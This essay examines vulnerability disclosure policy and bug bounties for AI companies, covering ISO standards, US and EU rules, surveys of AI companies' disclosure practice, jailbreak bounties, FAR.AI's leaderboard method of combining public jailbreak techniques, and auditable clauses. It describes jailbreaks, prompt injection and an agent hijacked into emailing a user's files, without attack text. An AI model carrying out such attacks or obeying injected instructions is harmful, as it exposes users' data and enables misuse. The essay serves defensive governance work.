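Software has standards of all three kinds. Large software companies commonly pay for reports. The specifications and laws cover how a company receives and handles reports, but leave payment up to the company.

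### What software standards and laws require

Two international bodies, ISO and the IEC, publish the main standards for handling vulnerability reports. ISO/IEC 29147, from 2014, covers how a company receives reports from outsiders, keeps them informed and tells users about the fix. ISO/IEC 30111, from 2013, covers the work inside the company, from checking the report and finding the cause to releasing a fix. Katie Moussouris helped write both standards. Both are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them.

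In September 2020, CISA required US federal civilian agencies to set up channels for reporting vulnerabilities, in directive BOD 20-01. Each agency had 180 days to publish a disclosure policy and write procedures for handling reports. In the policy, the agency had to promise not to pursue legal action against people who tested in good faith. The policy could start with a single system, but the agency had to keep adding systems until all those accessible from the internet were covered, within two years. CISA stated in the directive that agencies did not have to run bounties.

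The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to have a coordinated disclosure policy, provide a contact address for reports, and fix vulnerabilities without delay. They must also warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The duty to warn began in September 2026, and most of the other duties apply from December 2027. In the act's preamble, lawmakers acknowledge that flaws can fetch high prices on the black market and that manufacturers should be able to offer bounties, but the act doesn't require them to do so.

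| Text | Who has to follow it | Reporting channel | Handling process | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 29147 | Companies that adopt it | Required | Mostly left to ISO/IEC 30111 | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 30111 | Companies that adopt it | Left to ISO/IEC 29147 | Required | Not required |
| BOD 20-01 | US federal civilian agencies | Required | Required | Not required |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers that sell software and connected devices in the EU | Required | Required | Not required |

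Payment would be much harder to require than a contact address for reporting flaws. A regulator can easily check whether the address exists and whether anyone answers it. If the regulator required payment, it would also have to set prices and scope, because otherwise a company could comply by offering $10 for flaws in one minor web page.

AI companies couldn't adopt all of CISA's rules unchanged. Under those rules, an agency can't restrict testing to vetted people, which is sensible for a website but would be dangerous for a biology bounty. AI companies could more easily adopt the rule that an agency may ask a reporter to stay silent only for a reasonable, limited time.

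The Cyber Resilience Act probably already covers some AI flaws, such as the hijacking of an agent built into an app. A biology jailbreak fits less well, because the act concerns the security of products and their users, and such a jailbreak mainly endangers other people.

### How many AI companies accept reports

The broadest survey of AI companies' disclosure policies is *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, which covers 264 companies from product lists published by Gartner, a market research firm. Three researchers at the University of Edinburgh looked for each company's policy on the bounty platforms, through web searches and in the standard file that websites use for security contacts, then checked the company's own site.

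Of the companies studied, 40% ran a bug bounty and 16% ran a disclosure program without rewards. Another 8% offered only an email address or similar contact, and 36% had no reporting channel. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Companies that make models did better, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and only 8% lacking a channel. Among companies that sell data science platforms, 68% had no channel.

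Whether a policy accepted an AI flaw depended heavily on the kind of flaw, as these examples show.

| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by questioning it (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 |
| False statements (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

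The numbers are small because most companies don't mention these flaws. These companies may still accept reports. Cursor, a maker of coding tools, has fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy never mentions AI vulnerabilities. The researchers also couldn't see inside private programs, and their data end in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its public safety bounty.

Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents that the researchers linked to companies in their sample, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The true gap may be smaller, because the incidents come largely from news stories, which cover visible failures more often than hidden security flaws.

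A second survey, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), compares nine leading developers using evidence up to June 3, 2026. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. One indicator in the index is whether a developer rewards or formally recognizes reports of unsafe model behavior. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had no public program. Meta's bounty covered only privacy and security problems, such as extracting a model's training data, and xAI's explicitly excluded model behavior. Google paid for some AI flaws, while Anthropic and OpenAI also paid for jailbreaks.

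Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI a C+ for risk assessment and failed all four developers that had no public bounty program. Bounties are one of six indicators behind that grade, so they can't explain the difference on their own.

A year before its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers. OpenAI's entry then described an early-access scheme for safety researchers, with no announced payments. Its 2026 entry described a bounty of up to $25,000 for biology jailbreaks. None of the other six developers' entries changed as clearly. The 2026 index is incomplete, though. It leaves out OpenAI's public safety bounty, and the institute relied on public documents and on survey answers from only five of the nine companies.

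Paying for ordinary security flaws is therefore fairly common among AI companies, while paying for jailbreaks is still the practice of a few.

### What AI companies and governments have committed to

The oldest and most explicit promise about bounties dates from July 2023. At the White House, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, committed to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes to incent the responsible disclosure of weaknesses". They could instead add AI systems to a bounty they already had. The companies gave unsafe behavior as one example of a weakness, but the second option made the promise easy to keep. Meta, for example, could keep it by adding its AI products to its existing security bounty, while still refusing to pay for jailbreaks.

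In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, a larger group signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a list of voluntary promises. One was "to incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". An incentive could be money, but a company might argue that public credit is enough.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted 16 original signatories and four that joined later. It found that 12 companies had published the kind of safety policy the signatories had promised. So some signatories hadn't kept even the main promise, which is easy to check.

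Companies can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, the code's section on monitoring models after release mentions bug bounties only as an example of a suitable method. A company can therefore sign the code and use other methods. Mistral signed it, but the institute found no public bug bounty at the company.

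The code gives more protection to independent evaluators, outside experts a company gives access to. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules. It also can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when a finding would be dangerous to release. The agreements for the biology bounties set no comparable limit.

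As these texts gained legal weight, bounties went from a named commitment to one option among several. In 2026, lawmakers and companies turned to audits instead. California, New York and Illinois all have laws that require large developers to summarize how much outside evaluators were involved in testing a new model. Illinois's law, SB 315, also requires independent audits. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Unlike SB 315, the accord isn't enforceable.

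An audit gives a government a report by a known date, even if no skilled hacker takes an interest, and makes somebody responsible for the conclusion. But auditors check what is on their list, which may not include a new kind of attack. They could partly cover that gap by checking how a company treats outsiders who report new attacks.

Voluntary promises also tend to weaken. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful. A company can likewise close a bounty whenever it becomes expensive or embarrassing.

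### The case for a common standard

The first reason for a standard is that developers test their own models and decide what to publish. The Future of Life Institute had to assume that official company reports were truthful because it couldn't verify them. Outsiders who report flaws provide a check that doesn't depend on which tests the company chose to run.

A skeptic could answer that outsiders already test public models without a bounty, and that nobody at the model's developer grades their results. Gray Swan (2026), for example, launched a public tracker that compares models on 17 sets of safety tests. Gray Swan funds these public evaluations itself, controls the findings and has a published conflict-of-interest policy. But it also earns money from private tests for AI developers, and it created 12 of the 17 test sets with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. The partnership didn't obviously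 help Nvidia, since one of its models was the most vulnerable to prompt injection, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

Public trackers may well be better than bounties for comparing models, but they don't help a customer who discovers that an agent has emailed her files to a stranger. She needs somewhere to send a report and someone who has to deal with it. This is a strong reason to have a reporting channel, but a weaker reason to pay her for the report.

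A standard could also make evidence comparable. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, how they compare across models, or how much stronger they should become as models improve. It makes seven recommendations and outlines a common standard.

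Even if developers ran bounties under common rules, their results wouldn't be comparable unless they also agreed on how to count testers' effort and what qualifies as a jailbreak. Suppose two developers offer the same reward for the same challenge. One attracts 300 testers, who find five jailbreaks, and the other attracts 30, who find one. The first developer looks worse, but its testers succeeded at half the rate, finding one jailbreak per 60 people instead of one per 30.

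The remaining argument is about fairness to researchers. In the Edinburgh study, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI included some form of safe harbor, compared with 18% of the others, and 65% committed to a response time, compared with 31%. Researchers' legal protection and their chance of a prompt answer therefore depend on which company's product they test.

Treating researchers badly also affects other people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that threatening researchers or breaking commitments to them can lead to vulnerabilities being made public, and they cite a researcher who publicly released six Microsoft vulnerabilities.

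Companies can treat researchers fairly without paying them, by answering promptly, explaining their decisions and not threatening them. But many may not do so voluntarily, since silence is safer for a developer that fears lawsuits. A legal duty to acknowledge reports would make silence riskier, because it would itself be a violation.

### The case against compulsory payment

A law that required bounties but left the scope to companies might achieve very little, because a developer could pay for flaws in its login page and exclude the flaws its critics care about. Letting a regulator write the scope could be worse, since the rules might be out of date within months and the regulator might not know which flaws are dangerous to demonstrate.

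The best approach is to require companies to accept reports of every dangerous kind of flaw but let them choose which ones to pay for. CISA's method of widening the scope in stages would also work. A developer might begin with agent hijacks, add cyber jailbreaks after six months, and add biology jailbreaks after a year, once it had staff who could handle them safely.

Cost is a serious problem for small developers, and checking reports might cost them more than the rewards do. Suppose a ten-person startup has to run a bounty and receives 20 reports a week, of which one is valid. If each report takes an hour and a half to check, checking takes 30 hours a week, most of one person's job, not counting the time needed to fix the problems found.

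Lawmakers can exempt small companies, and the state laws already apply their reporting duties to large developers. Startups that build on another company's model could have a lighter duty. The Edinburgh researchers suggest that these startups either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which model they use and where to report its flaws. Either option would take a few minutes per report.

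Large organizations can be overwhelmed too. After a flood of invalid submissions, curl ended its bounty and Google stopped taking product reports in its open-source program. Neither could have done so legally if the law had required them to pay for reports. A law could let companies suspend rewards while they keep reading reports of serious flaws, but then it would require little more than a reporting channel. The risk of being overwhelmed is probably the strongest practical argument against compulsory payment, since nobody knows how many reports AI tools will generate next year.

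Paying for jailbreaks of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, achieves very little after release. An attacker with a copy can retrain it to stop refusing, and then doesn't need a jailbreak. The developer can't recall or repair the copies, so it might only collect a list of attacks that work on them.

Prompt injection is different, because the person running the model wants its defenses to work, and a single rule for all models would not reflect this. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, says that companies hosting an open-weight model themselves want to know that it has "reasonable alignment built in". iAfrica reports that Gray Swan found open-weight models generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. A bounty before release would let the developer fix some of these weaknesses while it still can. After release, companies that host the model could respond to reports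 by adding their own classifiers or limiting what their agents may do.

Finally, a bounty can be mostly for show. A developer could get favorable coverage by offering $1 million for a jailbreak under conditions so strict that nobody can win. Moussouris criticized this as "bug bounty Botox". A formal standard could make the problem worse if regulators or customers only checked whether a bounty existed.

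Even if a company starts a bounty program for publicity, outsiders can hold it to the program's written promises, but only if those promises are specific and someone checks that the company keeps them. A standard should therefore measure how a company handles reports, and give no credit for the size of the top prize.

These objections are much stronger against a duty to pay for reports than against a duty to receive and handle them. Making payment common practice among the large developers is a more realistic aim than requiring it by law, because they can afford it and some already pay.

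### Two possible specifications

The Frontier Model Forum's rating scale could give developers a shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum intends it as a cross-vendor standard that teams making fixes can rely on. The Forum's members include several of the largest developers, so the scale has a better chance of adoption than one from an outside group. If developers adopt it, a researcher who reports the same jailbreak to three of them could expect similar ratings and might be able to argue for similar rewards.

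Before the Forum finishes the draft, it could test the scale by having staff at two companies separately rate the same 20 jailbreaks. The scale would work as a specification if they agreed on 18, but if they agreed on only ten, it would be little more than a shared set of terms.

Even a reliable scale would give companies no reason to open a reporting channel, answer reports or publish ratings. The scale also applies only to cyber misuse, so biology would still need something like GovAI's proposed standard.

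FAR.AI started from the attacks instead. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard on July 29, 2026, sets out attacks that a leading model should withstand. FAR.AI built the standard entirely from defenses that some developers already use, so a company that fails it can't plausibly claim that the problem is unsolved.

To test the four models on its leaderboard, FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built tools to combine them. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports testing each model against 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen with expert guidance. The tests covered chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological, explosive and cyber threats. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas.

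Two of the models withstood every attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that an attacker would have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak in either of them by this method, but less than $300 in either of the other two. These figures assume the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they measure relative difficulty and aren't market prices.

The gap between the models is too large to be luck, but the clean results support only a limited conclusion. By the rule of three, finding nothing in 1,000 random attacks means that fewer than about 0.3% of attacks generated the same way would work, but this limit doesn't apply to attacks that use a new idea. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard a floor and warns that passing doesn't certify a model as secure. It also found that jailbreaking experts could find many more successful attacks on some models than random search did.

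The Minimal Standard would be easier to make legally binding than a bounty. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. Developers that wanted public contracts would then have to meet it, even without a law covering AI companies in general.

However, developers could train their models to resist the listed techniques and neglect everything else. FAR.AI holds some attacks back and plans to raise the standard over time, which should help. Its independence is also a concern, because it tests unreleased models for many of the developers it would be judging. If governments start using the standard in contracts, a body that doesn't depend on developers for work should take over the testing, or at least repeat a sample of it.

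The standard and the biology bounties also define a universal jailbreak differently. A jailbreak that answers four of five forbidden questions counts as universal by FAR.AI's definition, but it would have failed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 challenge, which required answers to all five. One company could therefore honestly announce that nobody had found a universal jailbreak while another, with a similar model, announced several. Agreeing on one definition would take the industry little effort and would make all later results easier to compare.

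Neither specification replaces a bounty, because bounty hunters can find new attacks. The Forum's scale rates attacks somebody has already reported, and the Minimal Standard tests for attacks that are already public. Each valid bounty report could supply a test for the next version of the Minimal Standard, after the affected developers have had time to respond.

### Clauses an auditor could verify

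A developer can claim to "take outside reports seriously" without risk, because nobody can prove that it doesn't. An auditor needs clauses that set deadlines, require records and make someone responsible. The clauses below could go into a voluntary standard, a government contract or a law. Their time limits are suggestions.

| Clause | How the auditor checks it |
|---|---|
| The company accepts reports of every dangerous kind of flaw all year, including those it doesn't pay for | Sends harmless test reports from ordinary accounts at unannounced times |
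| Staff acknowledge a report within three business days and give a first decision within 30 days | Compares dates in a random sample of reports |
| The public rules state which flaws earn money, the minimum reward and when payment is due | Compares the rules with payment records |
| Every rejection has a written reason, and the researcher can appeal to an outside specialist | Has a specialist judge a sample of rejected reports without seeing the company's decision |
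| Staff rate each flaw on a published scale and record the tools they used for comparison | Has a second assessor repeat a sample of the ratings |
| The company doesn't sue or ban people who test within its rules, even if their finding is out of scope | Compares reporters' accounts with the list of suspensions, and checks for legal threats |
| A researcher may reveal that a flaw existed after 90 days, but not dangerous prompts or answers | Reads the agreements and interviews some of the researchers |
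| The company warns other affected developers within 14 days of confirming a jailbreak | Checks the dated messages and asks the recipients |
| A named executive approves any decision to leave a serious flaw open past its deadline | Compares signed approvals with the list of open flaws |

None of the clauses requires a company to pay rewards. The third applies only to companies that offer them, and a company that offers none would have to say so plainly. To encourage bounties, a buyer or government could add a minimum annual bounty budget for large developers, but it would need a rule for years in which nobody finds anything. The rule could let the company spend the unused money on paid testing, so that it wouldn't profit from making the challenge too hard.

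The auditor wouldn't have to read every report. If 60 reports drawn at random all met the deadline, the auditor could be about 95% confident that the company missed it for no more than 5% of all reports. The auditor would have to choose the sample itself, from a complete list that includes rejected reports and those the company marked as spam. Otherwise, the company could pass by leaving out its worst cases.

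Most of these checks need only dates, payments and correspondence, so the auditor can do them without seeing a working jailbreak. But judging rejections and severity ratings requires reading the prompts and answers. For biology, the company could let one or two cleared specialists read them on its premises, and the auditor would publish only how often the specialists disagreed with the company's staff.
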